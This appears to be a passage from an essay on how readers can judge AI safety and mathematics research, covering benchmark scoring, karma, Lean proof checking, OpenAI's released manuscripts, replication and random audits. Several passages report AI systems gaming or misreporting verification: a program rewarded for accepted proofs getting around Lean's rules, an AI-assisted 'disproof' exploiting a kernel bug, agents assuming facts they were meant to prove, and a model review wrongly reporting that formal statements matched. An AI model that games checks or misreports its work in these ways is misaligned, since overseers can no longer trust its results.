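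Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a test that a model could do well on without any judgement. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}\approx0.69$$

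This beats five of the 21 real models tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also show that a benchmark's correlation with capability depends on the scoring rule. On the same R-Judge answers, scores on a standard knowledge test correlated at 0.76 with F1 but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised. An author could therefore look for a scoring rule that makes a benchmark seem independent of capability.

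These studies show how misleading safety scores can be, but they don't measure how many papers or grant applications misuse the label. Silva and Oduro come closer to measuring this for papers. The first stage of their study classed 3,172 papers as safety research, and the second removed 990 of them (31%) because safety was only a minor part of the work. But the first stage deliberately kept doubtful papers, and the two models agreed only moderately on which to remove. The method also uses only titles and abstracts, so a capability paper could pass both stages if its abstract made safety sound like the main goal.

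### Known names and forum karma

Readers can also judge safety research by the organisations it names. The conference count included a search of the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection, so a filter that required one would reject nearly three-quarters of them. It would also reject a larger share over time, because the share with a connection fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

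The fellowship programme MATS led the most papers, with 48. The count credited a fellowship even if a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, which is fair to fellows who list a university as their affiliation. But this rule also makes the signal easy to fake, because adding an acknowledgment takes one sentence. A language model checked each mention, but it used only the paper's own text. The count doesn't show whether anyone has falsely acknowledged a fellowship, or whether papers with a known name are better. The audit experiments on prestige described earlier didn't test safety research separately, so the size of prestige's effect in this field is uncertain.

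Forum posts have their own proxy, karma, which is a score based on readers' votes. A training-data filter could use karma the way GPT-2's developers used Reddit votes. When LessWrong users voted on 74 older posts in a review, the results correlated with the posts' original karma at 0.36. Leaving out one post that users had downvoted because of its author raised the correlation to 0.43.

This is weak support for karma, because the two votes aren't independent. Many of the same people probably voted both times, and posts with high karma get more readers, who can then vote for them in the review. Even so, the relationship between karma and review votes seemed to fade above about 150 karma, where a filter would be choosing among the most popular posts.

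*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares the karma of posts on a related forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, with separate estimates of the posts' impact. The correlation was 0.4, but the sample was only eight posts, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

Karma also depends on how many people can follow a post. Community news can attract votes from everyone on a forum, while a post on the mathematics of agents may have only a few dozen qualified readers. A karma threshold would therefore tend to remove the theoretical work that conference filters already miss. The price and number of fake votes would matter as much for karma as for GitHub stars, but the comparisons above don't measure either.

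### The case for conventional filters

Reviewers have to read a paper before a conference accepts it, and the three conferences in the count accept only 20–30% of submissions. Nobody has to check a forum post before it appears, though readers can criticise it in the comments. Kirchner and colleagues found that the material they had collected varied greatly in form and quality, and they limited most of their analysis to arXiv and the Alignment Forum.

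Roytburg and Miller were studying collaboration, and for that purpose they had good reasons to leave out even arXiv preprints. Preprints haven't necessarily passed peer review, and they might have counted a paper twice if it appeared both on arXiv and at a conference. They would also have had to search arXiv by following links between authors or papers, which would have distorted their picture of who works with whom. Conference proceedings gave them a fixed list that anyone else can search again.

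Including more sources also doesn't guarantee better research. The 2026 database's creator thinks that many of its papers, perhaps most, lack substance, even after two rounds of selection. This is one newcomer's opinion, but a reader with little time could reasonably start with conference papers, especially in interpretability, where there are hundreds.

The same rule would work badly for a reader interested in AI control. Only nine conference papers on the subject appeared in eight years, so most of the useful work may be in preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts, which the reader would have to judge by their content.

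## Checks that are harder to fake

A reader who has to judge a forum post or laboratory report by its content can use several checks. They verify different things, so work that passes one may fail another.

| Check | What it confirms | Cost | Where it works | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who released the work | Minutes | Almost anywhere | Bad work by a real person |
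| Rerunning code | The files produce the reported numbers | Minutes to days | Work with public code and data | Invented data |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal theorem follows from its assumptions | Computing time and expert reading | Mathematics | A theorem that differs from the paper's |
| Replication | The result appears again in new data | Months or years | Studies that someone can repeat | Errors that both studies share |

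### Confirming who released the work

A journal or preprint server can ask every author to sign in with an ORCID identifier instead of letting the submitter type in their names. That would stop people from listing a research collaboration as authors without its knowledge, as some have done on arXiv. But anyone with an email address can open an ORCID record and fill in most of it. A record is better evidence if a university added the employment entry. An institutional email address is weaker evidence, as arXiv's experience with first-time submitters showed.

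Software developers can sign a release with a secret key so that anyone can confirm the files haven't changed since the key's owner signed them. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the project's trust, then signed the infected releases. The signatures were valid, but they couldn't show whether the code was safe or who Jia Tan was.

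### Rerunning code and calculations

Ana Trisovic and colleagues (2022) reran more than 9,000 files of R code that researchers had shared in a public archive. On the first attempt 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after an automatic clean-up. A failed rerun doesn't prove faking, since most of these failures probably came from missing files and changed software, but it is a reason to ask the author what went wrong.

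A successful rerun can also mislead. A script may just print a stored table, which a reviewer can detect by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. Invented data is harder to catch, because a correct analysis of it gives the same numbers every time. Rerunning the code behind the preprint that MIT disowned might not have revealed any problem.

AI agents can now redo many theoretical calculations from scratch. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics with unpublished answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for $116, or about $2.33 per calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27.

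The team had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers.

An agent's disagreement with a paper is useful only if the agent is very accurate. Suppose that 5% of papers contain a wrong calculation, and that the agent never repeats a paper's mistake. An agent that is right 98% of the time will disagree with all of the wrong papers and, through its own errors, with some correct papers, which make up 1.9% of the total. About 72% of its disagreements then point to a real mistake. For an agent that is right 54% of the time, as DeepSeek's was, only about 10% do, so an expert who checked its disagreements would waste most of the effort.

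These were well-posed problems with a single numerical answer, but a reader of a paper also has to judge whether the authors did the right calculation. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded each part of 63 tasks that involved re-deriving published physics results. Five models each fully solved between 49% and 68% of the tasks.

An agent may also agree with a published paper because it remembers the answer, without having checked it. *TheoPhysEval* mostly avoided this. Astra solved 46 of its 50 problems without web access, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the literature.

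### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether the proof establishes the theorem. AI has made this far easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own results.

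Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate this with a familiar inequality:

$$\sqrt{ab}\le\frac{a+b}{2}\qquad\text{for all } a,b\ge 0$$

If someone writes $a,b\ge 1$ in the formal version, Lean will accept a correct proof of it, but that proof doesn't cover $a=0.5$. Definitions can also behave unexpectedly. Lean sets the square root of a negative number to 0, so a version that allowed $a=10$ and $b=-1$ would reduce to $0\le 4.5$ for those values.

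A mistake in a theorem's statement can come to light if it makes the theorem false, because the proof will fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, that version is false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. Lean would still accept a valid proof if the mistake only made the theorem easier, so readers should look hardest for mistakes of that kind.

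Checking that a formal statement is right can mean reading a lot of code. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups, and considered the successful proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

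Lean's developers describe four levels of checking in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms | Nothing the theorem relies on is unfinished or simply assumed |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel checks them again |
| Comparator | The theorem matches a statement that the person checking wrote separately, and the code runs in isolation |

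They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, because a program rewarded for getting a proof accepted may find a way around the rules. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could make Lean accept any false theorem, even under comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they fixed it within an hour of the report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit different bugs in both.

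Such bugs are a reason to use more than one up-to-date checker. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug by accident, so there is no reason to doubt most checked proofs because of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solve or make progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

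Metadata could hardly separate good manuscripts from bad ones here, because they all came from the same company, model and repository, and outsiders had not had time to cite any of them.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

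About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is almost no evidence that Lean catches sign errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign.

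The presence of Lean code is itself a proxy. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a program that gave a point for any Lean file would score all 290 the same.

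Where the code does state a main theorem, someone still has to check that it matches the manuscript. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary AI-assisted review of 201 of OpenAI's formal results. In one, the manuscript describes a two-dimensional object, but the formal theorem doesn't require two dimensions. OpenAI had disclosed this in its notes, yet GPT-6 Astra's review of the whole project reported that the two versions matched. Shen and colleagues built a tool that narrowed the code a reviewer needed to read from 4,550 definitions and theorems to 24. They have not yet tested whether the tool makes reviews more accurate.

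Mismatches also occur inside long proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a preprint about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. In one step, the written version needs four extra derivatives, but the cited Lean result uses five. Lean has therefore checked a slightly different argument, though this doesn't make the written proof wrong.

The best estimate of how often formal statements depart from the original paper comes from *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents translated 20 optimisation papers into Lean, using between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper. All 20 projects passed Lean's checks. Experts then compared 494 formal statements with the papers and judged 473 (96%) faithful. The other 21 came from seven of the 20 papers. In some cases an agent had assumed a key fact it was supposed to prove.

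Language models can help with this comparison, but they sometimes accept a formal statement that is weaker than the paper's claim and sometimes reject one that covers it. Mickus and Petkevičius report results from *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which tested models on this task. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that Lean code covered a paper's claim, the formal statement was weaker. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code did cover.

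A count of proved theorems would be another proxy that people could game. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public campaign to find a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The campaign's site marked 88% of its entries as proved, but only three of its ten projects had proved their full claims. In one session, an AI model produced 21 correct theorems but made no progress on the open target.

Even if the code matched the paper perfectly, a reader would still have to judge whether the theorem matters and whether the paper credits earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a dispute over academic norms in some of OpenAI's earlier results, and a proof checker could not settle that dispute.

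### Replication

The strongest test of an empirical claim is to collect new data. Suppose a replication succeeds 90% of the time when the original result is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A successful replication then has a likelihood ratio of 18, compared with 3 for the signal in the earlier repository example. If 20% of original results are true, a success raises the probability that a given result is true to 82%, and a failure lowers it to under 3%. Small replications of weak effects are much less decisive.

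An independent replication is harder to fake than a citation file because an author can't simply add one to a paper, although a friendly laboratory could invent one. The main problem is that replications cover few papers. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but after eight years it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Missing details, lost materials and unhelpful authors hindered the work, so the completed experiments may not be typical of the rest.

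### Random audits

Nobody can afford to check everything this way, but people may behave honestly if they know that a check is possible. Suppose that successful faking brings a gain $B$ and costs $c$, that auditors check a random share $a$ of cases and always detect faking, and that getting caught brings a penalty $L$. Faking pays when

$$(1-a)B>aL+c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a<\frac{B-c}{B+L}$$

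With a gain of 100, a penalty of 400 and no cost, audits must cover at least 20% of cases to remove the incentive to fake. If audits catch only a share $d$ of the fakes they examine, the required coverage rises by a factor of $1/d$.

| Gain | Penalty | Cost of faking | Faking that an audit detects | Cases to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0 | All | 20% |
| 100 | 400 | 50 | All | 10% |
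| 100 | 400 | 0 | Half | 40% |
| 100 | 25 | 0 | All | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | All | 100% |

The last two rows show why audits work badly on anonymous accounts. Someone who loses an account can open another, so the penalty is at most the value of the lost account. A named researcher has more to lose. Retraction Watch reports that after it linked an author to a paper mill, a preprint server withdrew three of that author's manuscripts and a student association removed the author from its editorial board.

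A pseudonym with years of respected work behind it can be worth protecting, so long-standing users of AI safety forums are easier to hold to account than new ones. A site could ask newcomers for a refundable deposit instead, but that would exclude people who can't afford it.

Large penalties are unfair unless auditors can tell faking from honest error, even though raising the penalty seems to take fewer resources than doing more audits. Three-quarters of shared R files fail on the first run, so a rule that punished every failed rerun would mostly hurt careless or unlucky authors.

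Random selection avoids the bias that an auditor would reintroduce by choosing cases by affiliation. It also shows the condition of the whole collection. If 38 of 290 theorems have code that misses the main result, a reader who checks 20 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Declarations, lotteries and secret criteria

Institutions can also give people less reason to game proxies. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2013) recommends that funders and employers not use journal metrics to judge individual papers or researchers. The Leiden Manifesto (2015) sets out ten principles for using metrics. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues summarise the two as recommending that numbers support expert judgement rather than replace it, and that the people being assessed be able to check the data.

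This is good advice, but there is little evidence that signing changes decisions. In the Springer Nature survey described earlier, which came years after both documents, 55% of researchers said that assessors relied mostly or entirely on indicators. Reliance might have been higher without the documents, so comparing hiring decisions before and after institutions signed would be more informative. Adopting the principles also doesn't give assessors the time that expert reading takes.

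In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Suppose that 200 applications remain for 50 grants, each worth 100 to the applicant. A place in the draw is then worth 25, so a trick that costs 30 is not worth using. Under a strict ranking, the same trick would be worth using for anyone it moved into the top 50. A trick that costs less than 25 is still worth using in a partial lottery if it gets an application into the draw.

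The British Academy began using a partial lottery for its small grants in 2022 and reported that awards then went to a more diverse group of researchers and institutions. That is encouraging for applicants who lose out because of prestige bias, but the comparison is between different years and doesn't show whether the research was better. A lottery is also useful only for allocating something scarce, and can't determine whether a theorem is true.

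Criteria kept secret to prevent gaming still leak, as the research on strategic classification points out. Secrecy also conflicts with the principle that people should be able to check how others assess them. Frequent changes to the criteria make old tricks useless for a while, but honest authors must keep adapting too, and those with institutional support will find that easiest. An audit can instead publish its rules and keep only the random draw unpredictable. Comparator's rules are also public, and unless the software has a bug, knowing them doesn't help anyone prove a false theorem.
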